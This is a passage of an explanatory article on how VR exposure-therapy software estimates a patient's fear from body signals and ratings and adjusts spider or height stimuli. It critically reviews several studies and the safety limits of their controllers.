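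Alpha waves weaken where the brain is more active, so a negative value means more activity on the right, which researchers associate with withdrawing from something unpleasant. With alpha power of 4 on the right and 5 on the left, the index is −0.22. But people withdraw from disgusting things as well as frightening ones, and the evidence for the index is mixed. In one study that Wriessnegger and colleagues describe, the index changed when people walked a virtual plank on a skyscraper but not when they looked at emotional pictures. In another, pictures of snakes and spiders changed a different brain signal but not the index. Blinking and jaw-clenching can also overwhelm the recording.

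A therapist would also watch what the patient does. A frightened person may look away, lean back or refuse to go nearer, and a headset with eye tracking can detect a change of gaze immediately. Gaze data helps in interpreting the other signals. If a patient stares at the virtual floor, their skin conductance may settle because they have stopped looking at the spider, and a controller without gaze data would then bring the spider closer. But gaze is ambiguous too, since bored people also look away and some frightened people stare. Experiments often suppress behaviour because movement spoils electrical recordings. Wriessnegger and colleagues, for example, told their volunteers to minimise eye and body movements, so anyone who looked away would have been disobeying the instructions.

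### Arousal is not fear

Skin conductance and heart rate reflect arousal, which fear shares with other states, including excitement and disgust. The Alberta volunteers each tried two versions of the spider software, and 19 of the 22 found the reinforcement-learning version more stressful. Seventeen also found it more exciting, though the researchers report only the difference in stress as statistically significant. In a University of Vienna study, *Physiological reactions to fear of spiders* (Eder, 2020), people who were afraid of spiders reported more disgust than fear when shown pictures of them.

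Caffeine can also raise arousal. In the fear-of-heights experiment described in *An Investigation of Various Machine and Deep Learning Techniques*, participants avoided coffee and energy drinks and made sure they slept well beforehand. During the experiment, they sat on a chair and moved only their head and right hand, with the sensors on the left hand. These conditions don't hold for a patient who hurries to an appointment after two coffees.

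Stress detectors can mistake physical effort for mental stress, and they can also miss mental stress. Uendes and colleagues trained software on heart recordings from 127 people who did stressful mental tasks, rested, and did everyday activities such as walking and washing up. Their more elaborate model wrongly flagged about 58 per cent of the recordings made during moderate activity as mental stress. *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026) found that wearable sensors detected the strain of cycling well but misclassified half the episodes of psychological stress as rest. Adding cortisol, a stress hormone measured in saliva, removed much of the confusion, but a saliva test is too slow to guide a controller during an exposure session.

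Researchers disagree about how closely arousal follows anxiety. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues chose skin conductance level partly because earlier studies of VRET had found it strongly correlated with people's own ratings. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Depression Detection* reports that traditional bodily measures often correlate only weakly with anxiety. Both findings may be right, since the difference between resting and facing a spider is much larger than that between moderate and severe fear.

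### Turning a reading into a score

People's skin conductance differs widely even at rest, so a controller can't use the raw number. The usual solution is to rescale it:

score = 10 × (reading − resting minimum) / (assumed maximum − resting minimum)

The Alberta software takes the resting minimum from the mountain scene. It assumes a maximum of 20 microsiemens (a unit of conductance) for everyone, because readings typically fall between 1 and 20.

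Suppose someone rests at 2 microsiemens and can never exceed 10, however frightened they are. At their own limit they score

10 × (10 − 2) / (20 − 2) = 4.4

To score 7 they would need a reading of 2 + 0.7 × 18 = 14.6 microsiemens, which their body can't produce. The software will therefore classify them as too calm for the whole session, and a controller designed to hold distress at a target will keep trying to increase it. The gentler target of 3 is also too high for them, because it requires 7.4 microsiemens, about two thirds of the way up their range. For someone with an unusually wide range, the software makes the opposite error and eases off too soon.

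Scaling readings to a person's own maximum would fix the arithmetic, but finding that maximum means frightening the person as much as possible before treatment starts. Using their highest reading so far instead doesn't work early on, because a small rise would count as 10, the top of the scale.

Tognotti and colleagues compared ways of adjusting signals to the individual, using recordings from 52 people with a fear of spiders who watched spider films and then rested. Adjusting the full set of measurements to a personal baseline improved accuracy by 11 to 18 per cent compared with using the raw measurements, and the choice of formula made no clear difference. This is a good reason to record a baseline, but the software only had to distinguish watching a spider film from resting, and a baseline doesn't show how high a person's conductance can go.

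### How well software can infer fear

*Automatic Adaptation of Exposure Intensity in VR Acrophobia Therapy* (Balan, Moise and colleagues, 2019) describes a game for people afraid of heights. The game estimated players' fear from their brain waves, heart rate and skin conductance. Its estimates matched the players' own ratings 73 per cent of the time when the scale had two levels, relaxed and afraid, and 42 per cent of the time when it had four. Random guessing would give 50 and 25 per cent. The researchers tested the software on only four people, and had trained it on the same four.

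*An Investigation of Various Machine and Deep Learning Techniques*, the follow-up with eight people, shows how much such figures depend on the test. In cross-validation, researchers hold back part of their recordings, train the software on the rest and test it on the part held back. One method scored 99.5 per cent this way when distinguishing two levels of fear, but only 44 per cent, worse than chance, during live play. A likely reason for the gap is that each person supplied about 25,000 readings, taken fractions of a second apart, so almost every reading held back was nearly identical to one in the training data.

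Testing the software on people it was trained on has a similar effect. In *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring*, Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas (2026) found that scores on two well-known datasets rose by 27 to 61 points out of 100 when the same people or adjacent stretches of recording appeared in both training and testing. On a third dataset, the software did no better than chance when tested without this overlap. Tognotti and colleagues found a subtler form of this overlap, in which researchers calculate a person's baseline from the same minutes of rest that they later use in the test.

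| Task | Lenient test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of heights, two levels (*An Investigation of Various Machine and Deep Learning Techniques*) | over 99% | 79–90% |
| Fear of heights, four levels (same study) | 99% | 43–53% |
| Spider film or rest (Tognotti and colleagues) | 89–93% | 77–85% |

The figures for fear of heights come from the best of several methods, so they are too optimistic even under the stricter test. The last row is about detecting whether a person is being shown a spider, which therapy software already has on record. The software needs a measure of how frightened the person is, and the best method was wrong about half the time when it sorted fear into four levels. *Multi-Input CNN-LSTM deep learning model for fear level classification* reports a better result from a study of 30 people speaking to a virtual audience, in which software sorted anxiety into four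 levels with 80 per cent accuracy on people it had not been trained on.

Fewer studies have tested sensors in daily life. Elgendi, Markov and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable devices for anxiety assessment*, reviewed 26 studies and found only four in real-world settings. Average accuracy was 77 per cent with one kind of signal and 82 per cent with several, but individual results ranged from 43 to almost 100 per cent. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) attributes the drop in performance outside the laboratory to movement, devices that people take off, and misleading circumstances. *Take it Personally* (2026) reports that models trained in laboratories rarely work in real life, and it addresses the easier task of detecting whether an emotional event was intense. A home therapy app would face most of these problems, and nobody would be there to notice a loose sensor.

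### Predicting fear without sensors

Eder's study tested whether body signals give software any information it could not get without them. She recruited 55 people and analysed data from 52. Participants saw 175 spider pictures for five seconds each, along with some neutral ones, and rated their fear from 0 to 100 while instruments recorded skin conductance, heart activity, pulse, breathing and pupil size.

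A person's rating of a picture could be predicted mostly from their ratings of earlier pictures and other people's ratings of the same picture. A simple model using only these two predictors explained about 60 per cent of the variation in ratings, with an average error of 13 points. Adding body signals improved the predictions little. Eder reports that skin conductance and breathing were higher for spider pictures than for neutral ones, but the average skin conductance values printed in the thesis are lower for spider pictures. The size and number of spiders in a picture didn't help predict ratings either, so designers may be wrong to assume that a bigger spider is more frightening.

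The comparison somewhat favours ratings, because someone who tends to give high numbers will keep giving them, which helps a model predict the next number whatever the person feels. Skin conductance also changes slowly, so five seconds with a still picture is a weak test of it, and Eder cites a study suggesting that it may respond only to very strong fear. A spider jumping about in a headset might produce clearer readings. Still, ratings were the most useful information and the easiest to collect, since a therapy program can gather them with a slider.

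In *SpiderNets*, Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues (2025) predicted fear from the image alone. They adapted existing image-recognition models to 313 pictures rated by 148 people afraid of spiders. On new pictures and new raters, the best single model missed the group's average rating by 9.8 points out of 100 and one person's rating by 25.8. With an error that large, the model could predict a rating of about 50 for a picture the patient would rate at 75. Errors for group averages were also largest for the mildest and the most frightening pictures, and errors on the most frightening ones matter most for an upper limit.

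Pegler and colleagues consider the model accurate enough to help a clinician rank pictures, which seems reasonable for a first draft of a fear hierarchy. The clinician should then correct the draft using the patient's own ratings. Eder's model, which used each person's earlier ratings and other people's ratings of the same picture, had about half the error for individuals.

### Asking the person

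A SUDS rating is the closest available measure of what a person feels. The studies of fear of heights counted the software as correct when it agreed with the player's rating, so they can't show that sensors are more accurate than ratings.

Ratings also have faults. Giving one interrupts the exposure and draws attention away from the spider. In the heights game, players rated their distress by pointing a virtual laser at a panel after each level, so no rating recorded the worst moment during a level. The Alberta volunteers could always see a scale and change their rating. The software recorded the rating every second, but it might be a minute old if someone was too absorbed or frightened to change it. Uendes and colleagues add that self-reports are prone to errors of memory and reporting, and are less reliable in people with alexithymia, who have trouble recognising their own emotions.

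People also deliberately misreport their distress. A patient might say 40 instead of 70 to please the therapist or look brave. Underreporting is the dangerous error because the software may respond by raising the intensity. Another patient might exaggerate and say 90 to make the spider go away. This rating is inaccurate, but it still shows that the person wants less intensity, which is what a safety limit has to detect.

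The timing of a questionnaire also matters. In Eder's study, a fear-of-spiders questionnaire completed at home before the experiment correlated only 0.27 with people's average rating of the pictures, compared with 0.63 when they completed it straight after the session. A screening form is therefore a weak basis for choosing a starting intensity, and a few ratings of mild pictures at the start of the session would probably work better.

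Ratings and sensors gave different results in the Alberta study. When the target rose from 3 to 7, skin conductance went up clearly in all 22 people using the reinforcement-learning version, but ratings went up clearly in only 19. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues trust the sensor more, arguing that people have difficulty reporting their inner states. But the software was rewarded for moving skin conductance towards the target, so it may have found spiders that raised conductance without raising fear as much. The ratings are the more independent check because they didn't affect the reward.

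### When the signals disagree

Averaging the signals is a bad solution because a low reading can mask a high one. Suppose a patient rates their distress at 90 out of 100, or 9 on a ten-point scale, while their skin conductance scores 3. The average is 6, so a controller with a target of 7 would make the spider more frightening, even though the patient has just reported being close to the worst distress they have ever felt.

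A safer rule is to increase the intensity only when the signals agree, and to stop increasing it at a single credible sign of trouble. Easing off unnecessarily can weaken the treatment, but increasing the intensity for someone already in severe distress can take them past what they agreed to.

| Disagreement | Possible reasons | Cautious response |
|---|---|---|
| High rating, calm body | Narrow range of conductance, loose electrode, shame or disgust | Act on the rating and reduce the intensity |
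| Low rating, aroused body | Excitement, movement, heat, caffeine, a rating shaded to please | Hold the intensity and ask again |
| Calm body, eyes turned away | Avoidance or boredom | Hold the intensity and ask |
| No rating when asked | Absorption, or too much distress to answer | Hold, then reduce if there is still no answer |

A therapist in the room may reasonably depart from the first row, for instance when a patient has agreed to stay with a high level of fear until it falls, but software on its own lacks the judgement to do this.

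Pegler and colleagues recommend that a system abstain when its prediction is very uncertain and leave the decision to a clinician. Wriessnegger and colleagues suggest cautious thresholds, logic that therapists can follow, and a way for them to override the software. Neither paper tested these safeguards. Abstaining also requires the software to estimate its own reliability, and that estimate can be wrong. In one comparison by Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas, a model's confidence scores differed from its actual accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. When they adjusted the scores using data from separate people, the gap fell to about 5 points.

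Software that frightens people should treat a lost signal as unknown and make nothing more intense until the signal returns or the person says they are ready. The follow-up heights game instead replaced implausible readings with the average of the previous five seconds. If a sensor had failed from the start, the game filled in standard values, including 1 microsiemens for skin conductance and 75 beats a minute for heart rate. Those are the readings of a relaxed person, so a player with a broken sensor would appear calm.

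## How therapy software chooses the next stimulus

After the software estimates someone's distress, it has to decide how to change the stimulus. The best-described systems all use spiders, which are easier to model and adjust than, for example, a room full of strangers.

### Fixed rules

*Personalized Virtual Reality Human-Computer Interaction for Psychiatric and Neurological Illnesses* (Kritikos, Alevizopoulos and Koutsouris, 2021) reports a test in Athens of a rule-based system on 36 people with diagnosed spider phobia. Participants sat in a virtual office while spiders came out from behind boxes, crossed the room and disappeared behind other boxes. Some went under the participant's chair on the way.

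Two electrodes on the fingers took 100 readings a second. The readings fall as the skin conducts better, so a low number means more sweating. The software divided each reading by the person's resting value. A result near 1 means the person is about as calm as at the start, and a lower result means more arousal. The researchers set two target bands, 0.7 to 0.8 for mild anxiety and 0.4 to 0.5 for high anxiety.

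The software then calculates a correction:

correction = desired value − measured value

The desired value is the bottom of the band, which is 0.7 in the mild phase and 0.4 in the strong phase. Someone whose measured value is 0.9 in the mild phase is too calm, so their correction is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Someone at 0.5 in the same phase is too anxious, so their correction is +0.2. A negative correction makes the spiders more frightening, and a positive one makes them less frightening.

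The correction changes five features together: how often new spiders appear, how high they jump, how fast they move, how big they are and how likely they are to approach. For example, the chance that a new spider heads for the participant is

probability = (1 − (correction + 0.6) / 1.4)²

This gives 51 per cent for the calm person and 18 per cent for the anxious one. The calm person's spiders are about 1.5 times the designer's original size, while the anxious person's are slightly smaller than the original.

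Because the correction grows with the distance from the target, it is usually largest at the start of a phase. The strong phase immediately followed a minute of rest. A participant who had fully calmed down would start it with a correction of 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the formula would send every new spider towards the chair at nearly 2.7 times its original size. A fear hierarchy instead starts with the mildest item.

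### What happens if the sign is wrong

The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the correction. One sentence states that a negative correction calls for a stronger stimulus because the user is more scared than desired. But in the equation, a negative correction means that the measured value is above the desired one, so the user is calmer than desired. The paper later describes the rule correctly, and the results make sense only if the software followed that version.

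A system rebuilt from the faulty sentence would show more frightening spiders to people who were already too frightened. For the person who measures 0.5 in the mild phase, the chance of a spider approaching should drop to 18 per cent, but the reversed sign would make it 51 per cent. If the person then sweated more and their value fell to 0.4, the chance would rise to 62 per cent and the spiders would grow again. Each increase in fear would lead to a stronger stimulus, which would be likely to cause more fear.

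This mistake would be easy to miss in a casual trial, because a calm colleague would see small, slow spiders and might conclude that the software was gentle. Programmers can check for it without frightening anyone by feeding the software made-up readings that show rising anxiety and confirming that the spiders become milder.

### How well the rules worked

Half of the participants used the adaptive version. The other half saw a pre-recorded sequence, with a few small, slow spiders in the mild phase and a greater number of larger, faster ones in the strong phase. Each phase lasted a minute.

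| Average time, out of 60 seconds | Adaptive | Pre-recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Mild phase: inside the band | 44.6 | 27.6 |
| Mild phase: more anxious than the band | 3.9 | 12.6 |
| Strong phase: inside the band | 40.5 | 16.6 |
| Strong phase: more anxious than the band | 4.2 | 18.8 |

Over both phases, the adaptive group spent about twice as long in the intended state. It also spent less than a third as long above the band, which matters more for limiting distress.

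The same recording affected people differently. In the strong phase, three viewers spent more than 44 of the 60 seconds above the band, while three others never went above it. A milder recording would have helped the first three but left the others even further below the target. The adaptive version did not suit everyone either, since one participant spent about 18 seconds of each phase above the band.

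The software adjusted the scene using the same sensor that supplied the experiment's scores. The experiment therefore shows that the rules can keep a skin reading within a band, which is weaker evidence that they can control fear. In the questionnaire after the session, participants rated how real the scene felt, not how frightening it was. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the settings arbitrarily. A clinician could also take control at any time.

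Each person had a single five-minute run, and the researchers did not test whether the phobia had eased. The "recovery duration" in the paper is only the number of seconds the skin reading took to return to its resting value. Kritikos and colleagues also suggest that their method can distinguish patients who need many sessions from those who need only one, but they would have had to treat patients and follow them up to test this.

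### Learning during the session

Rules like these make every feature of the spider stronger or weaker together, as if everyone feared the same things. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues designed the Alberta system to find out what frightens each person. Five of its spider's features have three settings each and the sixth, hairiness, has two, which makes 486 possible spiders.

The software uses a simple form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. It keeps a table with a value for every change it could make to every spider. After each change it uses the reward, which is highest at the target, to update the value of that change. The standard formula is

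new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value available from the new spider − old value)

where α sets how fast the software learns and γ how much later rewards count. The software usually makes the change with the highest value, but 5 per cent of the time it picks one at random, in case something it has neglected works better.

In an example the researchers adapted from their logs, the target is 7. A walking spider produces a reading of 4 and a reward of 0.47. The software makes the spider move more, and the reading rises to 6 and the reward to 0.93. It then makes the spider jump, which brings the reading to 7 and the reward to its maximum of 1. The table now contains some evidence that movement affects this person.

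However, the method has little time to learn, because a 280-second session with a change every 20 seconds shows only 14 spiders. Six features that can each go up or down give 12 possible changes, so the full table has 486 × 12 = 5,832 entries, although some are unusable because a feature is already at its limit. One session can update only a tiny fraction of the table. The researchers expect the method to do better over repeated sessions, but they tested only one session.

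### Learned choices against rules

For comparison, Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues adapted the Athens formulas to their own spider. This rule-based version also changed one feature at a time, chosen at random from those its rules allowed. All 22 volunteers tried both versions, and half started with each.

The researchers measured accuracy as the average squared distance from the target. The table gives these averages, with the square root in brackets as a rough guide to the size of a typical miss.

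| Measure and target | Learned | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance, target 3 out of 10 | 3.31 (1.8) | 2.63 (1.6) |
| Skin conductance, target 7 out of 10 | 6.82 (2.6) | 22.34 (4.7) |
| Own rating, target 30 out of 100 | 367 (19) | 273 (17) |
| Own rating, target 70 out of 100 | 891 (30) | 1,538 (39) |

The versions did not differ significantly at the low target. At the high target, the learned version came significantly closer on both measures but still fell short. Average skin conductance rose from about 4 to about 6 during the high phase, and only some volunteers reached 7. The researchers think more time might have closed the gap. The rescaling formula may also be partly responsible, since it prevents people whose skin conductance has a narrow range from reaching 7.

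Of the 22 people, 19 found the learned version more stressful, and 15 found the rule-based version more pleasant. This would be expected if the rules left people well below a target of 7. It doesn't show that the learned version would treat a phobia better.

The comparison may also have put the rules at a disadvantage. In this version, the correction is the reading minus the target, divided by 10. With a target of 7, the lowest possible correction is (0 − 7) / 10 = −0.7, when someone is completely calm. But the published thresholds require a correction below −0.7 before a spider jumps or comes very close, and below −0.8 before it becomes large or black. If the software followed those thresholds, the rules could never choose the strongest settings for these features, and some of the learned version's lead came from having stronger spiders available. However, the rules choose a jumping spider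 in the paper's worked example, so the software may not have followed the published thresholds.

### Does each person fear a different spider?

The researchers also identified the spider that had produced each volunteer's highest reading and sorted these spiders into eight groups, each covering at most four volunteers. The four volunteers in one group reacted most to small, hairless, red spiders that moved a lot, and the four in another to large, hairy, grey ones that came very close.

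This fits the idea that people fear different features, but it is weak evidence. No volunteer saw more than a small share of the 486 spiders, and a peak reading may be partly a reaction to the previous spider. The researchers also found that volunteers reacted most strongly to spiders from their own group, but this was bound to happen because each person had been assigned to the group containing the spider that produced their highest reading. A better test would be to show people the same spiders on another day and check whether the same ones produced the highest readings.

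### The Alberta safeguards

The Alberta system has three built-in limits:

- It changes one feature by one step at a time. Going from the mildest spider to the strongest takes 11 changes, so the strongest cannot appear until 220 seconds into a session.
- Every feature has a fixed maximum, which gives the system a stimulus ceiling. The software can combine the settings in ways that no therapist has tried, but it can't invent a spider outside the 486.
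- It stops automatically if the person reaches maximum anxiety, which is a response ceiling.

The automatic stop depends on the sensor. If "maximum" means 10 on the software's scale, the stop triggers only at a reading of 20 microsiemens, so someone whose skin conductance never exceeds 10 microsiemens could panic without triggering it. The first two limits work even when the sensor is wrong.

The researchers also excluded people with a spider phobia, because they were not qualified to treat the condition, and watched the volunteers throughout. They say their approach to safety is at an early stage and recommend further measures that they have not yet adopted, including human control and formal verification (mathematical proof that software stays within set limits). *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2025) reports the same experiment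 more briefly, so the two papers do not count as two successful tests.

### Brain and heart signals

For VRSpi, the system from Graz University of Technology in Austria, Wriessnegger and colleagues train a separate classifier for each wearer, using examples of that person calm and frightened. The system doesn't use a formula for fear or a numerical target. They tested it on 21 healthy volunteers. None had a diagnosed phobia, but seven scored in the high range on a fear-of-spiders questionnaire.

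The examples come from a calibration stage in which the wearer spends 90 seconds in a bright, empty basement and then 90 seconds in a dirty, crumbling one with 100 spiders on the floor, 100 on the walls and 5 hanging in webs, all at the largest size. The software cuts each recording into half-second pieces, which gives 180 calm and 180 frightened examples. For each piece, it calculates the average heart rate and four versions of frontal alpha asymmetry, which compares the two sides of the front of the head.

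A method called a support vector machine then finds the boundary that best separates the two sets of examples. It scores each new reading by its distance from that boundary, negative on the calm side and positive on the frightened side.

The adaptive stage begins at level 1, with ten small spiders on the floor, ten on the walls and one in a web. Every 30 seconds the software averages the score and acts on it:

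| Average score | Next 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Below −0.5 | Up one level: another wave of spiders, 10 per cent larger |
| From −0.5 to 0.5 | Same level |
| Above 0.5 | Down one level: the latest wave disappears |

The middle zone stops the software from switching levels every time the score fluctuates around zero. There are five levels and ten rounds, so a person whose signals always look calm reaches the top level after two minutes. After each round, the volunteers rated their fear by holding up fingers, but the software did not use these ratings.

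### The problem with the calibration

Every participant faced about 200 of the largest spiders before any adaptation began. For a person with a severe phobia, this would be flooding, without the adaptation that is supposed to protect them. Patients would have to agree to it specifically, because consent to gradual exposure does not cover it. Flooding might also change the fear the software is about to measure. Therapists could avoid this by calibrating with less frightening spiders, but the classifier would then have no example of the person in strong fear.

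Besides the spiders, the frightening calibration scene had different basement walls and a flickering light, and it always came second. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise a reaction to the light or the passing of time. A third recording, in the same basement without spiders, would help to separate these effects from fear.

Heart rate adds less information than the number of examples suggests. The headset measured it only once every five seconds, so ten half-second examples in a row could share one reading, and the 180 frightened examples contain about 18 separate readings.

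### Why heart rate did not rise

Heart rate did not rise with the level. The median was in the mid-70s at levels 1 and 2, about 70 at levels 3 and 4, and about 72 at level 5. According to the results section, no two levels differed significantly. According to the discussion section, however, heart rate was significantly lower at level 5 than at level 2, possibly because people either got used to the spiders or froze, which can slow the heart.

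The way the software assigned levels is another possible explanation. It moved people up only when their brain and heart signals looked calm and moved them back down when the signals suggested fear, so the higher levels should contain more readings from people who were coping well. Comparing heart rate across levels therefore can't show how more spiders affect the heart. Researchers would have to assign the levels at random to find that out.

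If some people do freeze and their pulse slows in terror, a controller that relies on heart rate could classify them as calm and add more spiders. VRSpi combines heart rate with brain signals, but the study does not show that this prevents the error.

Wriessnegger and colleagues also sorted the recordings afterwards into low levels (1 and 2) and high levels (4 and 5). Their best method, which used the strength of several kinds of brain wave across the whole head, was right 88 per cent of the time. The best result with frontal alpha asymmetry alone was 75 per cent. The live system used the asymmetry index because it is quick to calculate and has a basis in theory. The paper does not describe keeping each person's recordings together when splitting the data, so these figures may come from the lenient kind of test.

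In the university's announcement, *TU Graz Presents Neuroadaptive VR System for the Treatment of Arachnophobia*, Jarke (2026) goes further than the study by writing that adjusting the intensity avoids over- and under-stimulation. The study had no comparison group with a fixed or random sequence, and the researchers did not examine how quickly the loop responded or whether it swung back and forth between levels. Jarke does call VRSpi a prototype and notes the practical obstacle that fitting the electrode cap takes trained staff.

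### Measuring how quickly fear settles

Average arousal can hide differences between people. Two patients may have the same average heart rate even though one calms down soon after each scare and the other stays tense. Mohamed and colleagues tried to measure such differences over seven sessions each with 55 people who reported a fear of spiders but had no diagnosis.

The software replaces the spiders with a beach or a reading room when the person's heart rate goes above 120 beats a minute. The paper also describes a more sensitive rule, which compares the person with their own baseline. If heart rate stays at least one standard deviation above the baseline for ten seconds, or head movement does so for five seconds, the software holds the difficulty steady and gives a breathing exercise of 30 to 45 seconds. After three such pauses within five minutes, it keeps the difficulty fixed for the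 rest of the block. After five minutes without a pause, it moves the person up a level.

The new element is the analysis. The researchers borrowed a model from economics called GARCH, which describes prices that alternate between quiet and turbulent periods. In its simplest form,

variance now = δ + β × (last surprise)² + γ × (last variance)

A surprise here is the gap between a reading and the model's prediction, and δ is a constant. The turbulence has a persistence of β + γ and a half-life of ln(0.5) / ln(β + γ) readings. At one reading a second, it halves in about 7 seconds if the persistence is 0.90 and about 69 seconds if it is 0.99. A therapist might treat a long half-life as a reason to wait before moving up a level. In this study, the model only analysed the data and did not choose which spiders to show.

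The published analysis probably did not measure how quickly participants calmed down. Its fit statistics imply about 55 data points per session, which matches the number of participants rather than the number of seconds. If each data point represents one participant, the model described differences between participants, and its half-life has nothing to do with how quickly any of them calmed down.

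The other results are also hard to trust. The paper reports that scores on a spider-fear questionnaire fell by about a third, but it also states that the study did not use that questionnaire. Some passages contain placeholders where numbers should be. Time spent per session rises from the first session to the last in one table and falls in another. The median of the participants' average heart rates in the first session was 119.7, so the 120-beat rule should have interrupted many of them repeatedly. The study also had no control group, so even a real fall in fear could have come from ordinary exposure or from filling in the same form twice.

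### Predicting before acting

All these systems adjust the stimulus after the patient reacts. FFG's *XR Therapy*, an entry in the project database of Austria's research funding agency, describes a plan to anticipate reactions. The University of Vienna leads the project, which runs from December 2025 to November 2028 with €379,552 in funding. It starts with spider phobia and tobacco addiction and includes a trial with outpatients. It has not yet published results.

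One way therapy software chooses the next stimulus is model predictive control. The software uses a model of the patient to predict the effects of several possible sequences of stimuli, picks the best sequence, carries out only the first step, then measures the patient's response and plans again. Suppose the model predicts that bringing a spider closer will raise distress to 60 now and to 85 within a minute. If the patient's limit is 70, the software can reject the move before making it, whereas a fixed rule would have to wait until distress passed the limit.

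This protection depends on how accurate the prediction is. The image model of Pegler and colleagues missed individual ratings by about 26 points out of 100, so an image with a predicted rating of 60 could turn out to be an 86. A careful designer would leave enough margin to cover the upper end of the likely range.

The project's other method, Bayesian optimisation, is meant for problems where only a few trials are practical. The software estimates how the patient would react to each possible stimulus and how uncertain each estimate is, then uses both to choose the next one. This should take fewer trials than changing features at random, and so cause less unnecessary distress. But the method often selects stimuli whose effects are uncertain, because they might be the best. The most uncertain stimulus could also be the worst one for that patient, so the software needs a rule against trying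 anything that might plausibly exceed the limit.

### Pictures of a person's own worries

The systems so far choose from a prebuilt library, but generative AI can make a new stimulus for each person. In the Worry Gallery, researchers in Dresden used it to generate images of people's own worries and displayed them in mixed reality, which combines virtual objects with the real surroundings. According to TU Dresden's *Worry Gallery paper published* (2026), the images caused more anxiety than neutral ones in a pilot study of 34 healthy adults, particularly when people found them realistic and accurate.

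Comparing the images with neutral ones does not show how much personalization adds, since a generic picture of a car crash would probably also cause more anxiety than a neutral scene. The link between accuracy and anxiety could also run in either direction, because a person who is already upset by a picture may judge it to be truer to life. The study tested whether the images caused anxiety and did not test their use in treatment.

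Such images could still be useful in therapy, because worries about illness, money or losing a child are hard to stage in a clinic. They also remove a safeguard, since a therapist can review all the settings of a virtual spider but not every picture an image generator might produce. A stimulus ceiling for generated images would have to work differently. For example, the therapist could approve each picture before the patient sees it. That would be practical for images prepared before the session but much harder for images that change every few seconds.

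### Who took part, and whether they recovered

| System | People tested | Compared with | Change in phobia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens rules | 36 with diagnosed spider phobia | Pre-recorded sequence | Not measured |
| Alberta learning system | 22 without the phobia | Rule-based version | Not measured |
| VRSpi | 21 without a diagnosis | Nothing | Not measured |
| Heart-rate rules with volatility analysis | 55 with self-reported fear | Nothing | Lower fear scores, unreliably reported |
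| Worry Gallery | 34 healthy adults | Neutral images | Not a treatment study |

None of these studies shows that automatic adaptation helps people recover. The Athens study tested people with a phobia but did not track whether the phobia changed, and the only study that reports a change in fear had no control group.

Reviews of the wider field also describe it as immature. Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) for virtual reality exposure therapy (VRET)*, screened 377 records published up to November 2025 and included 23 articles. They report that in more than half of the machine-learning papers, researchers set goals or judged results without involving therapists or patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Virtual Reality in Mental Health Care*, another 2026 review, describes studies that use AI to detect anxiety in virtual reality as mainly technical proofs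 of concept.

Leaving out therapists and patients affects which targets the software is given. The Alberta researchers chose 3 and 7 because two well-separated numbers would make the data easier to analyse. That is reasonable in an engineering experiment, but a therapist would have needed a clinical reason for each number, and a patient might have refused the higher one.

Wriessnegger and colleagues propose testing VRSpi over several sessions with people who have a clinical phobia, and measuring how close they can get to a real spider before and after. Such a trial would also need a group that sees the spiders in a fixed order, to test whether the adaptation itself helps, and ideally another group in which a therapist or the patients' own ratings set the pace. If all the groups improved equally, the simpler methods would be preferable because they need no electrodes and a therapist can more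 easily predict what they will do.

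## Why the system overshoots, and how its choices can be limited

A controller can push someone too far even when its sensor is working. In the Alberta study, average skin conductance stayed below the high target of 7, but individual peaks reached or passed it. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues sorted the volunteers into eight groups. The average peak was exactly 7 in one group and between 7.3 and 9 in the other seven. Elsewhere the paper gives 8 as the highest reading from anyone, so the exact size of the peaks is uncertain. Such peaks can come from the reward, the way the software learns, the timing of its changes or a goal with no upper limit.

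### A reward that treats too much fear like too little

The Alberta software learns from a bell-shaped reward that runs from −1 to 1 and peaks at the target. In the logged example with a target of 7, readings of 4, 6 and 7 earned 0.47, 0.93 and 1. This curve reproduces all three:

reward = 2 × exp(−(*m* − 7)² / (2 × *w*²)) − 1

Here *m* is the reading, exp means *e* raised to the power in brackets, and *w*, the width of the curve, is about 3.8. Squaring the gap between reading and target removes its sign, so the curve is symmetric. Readings of 4 and 10 are equally far from the target of 7, and both earn 0.47. *Arachnophobia Exposure Therapy using Experience-driven Procedural Content Generation via Reinforcement Learning (EDPCGRL)* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2021) gives the exact formula for the team's earlier computer simulation. That formula uses a wider curve and a different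 scaling, but with a target of 7 it also gives 0.47 at both 4 and 10.

The software therefore gets the same feedback whether a patient is mildly uneasy or at the top of the scale. A separate rule stops the session automatically, but only at maximum anxiety. At a reading of 9, the session continues and the reward is still 0.74.

A designer can correct this by making the curve narrower above the target. In the last column below, the width is 3.8 up to the target and 1.5 above it.

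| Reading | Symmetric reward | Asymmetric reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.74 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.47 | −0.73 |

Suppose one spider always produces a reading of 5, and another is equally likely to produce 7 or 9. With the symmetric reward, the unpredictable spider earns 0.87 on average and the milder one 0.74, so the software will learn to choose the unpredictable one. The asymmetric reward lowers the unpredictable spider's average to 0.41, so the software will learn to choose the milder one.

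The asymmetric reward also makes the exposure weaker. If a patient's reactions vary by a point in either direction, aiming at 7 gives an average reward of 0.77, while aiming at 6 gives 0.87, so the software would settle below the level the therapist asked for. The Alberta system already fell short of its high target. The width of 1.5 is also a value judgement, because it sets how much insufficient fear to accept in order to avoid a given amount of excess fear. A therapist and a patient are better placed to make that judgement than a programmer.

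Even with a lopsided reward, points from the other spiders can make up for one that takes the patient to 10, the top of the scale. A session with thirteen spiders at 7 and one at 10 earns 12.3 points in total, while a session with all fourteen at 5 earns 10.4, so the software would choose the first. If 10 is unacceptable, the designer has to forbid it separately.

### Learning by trial and error

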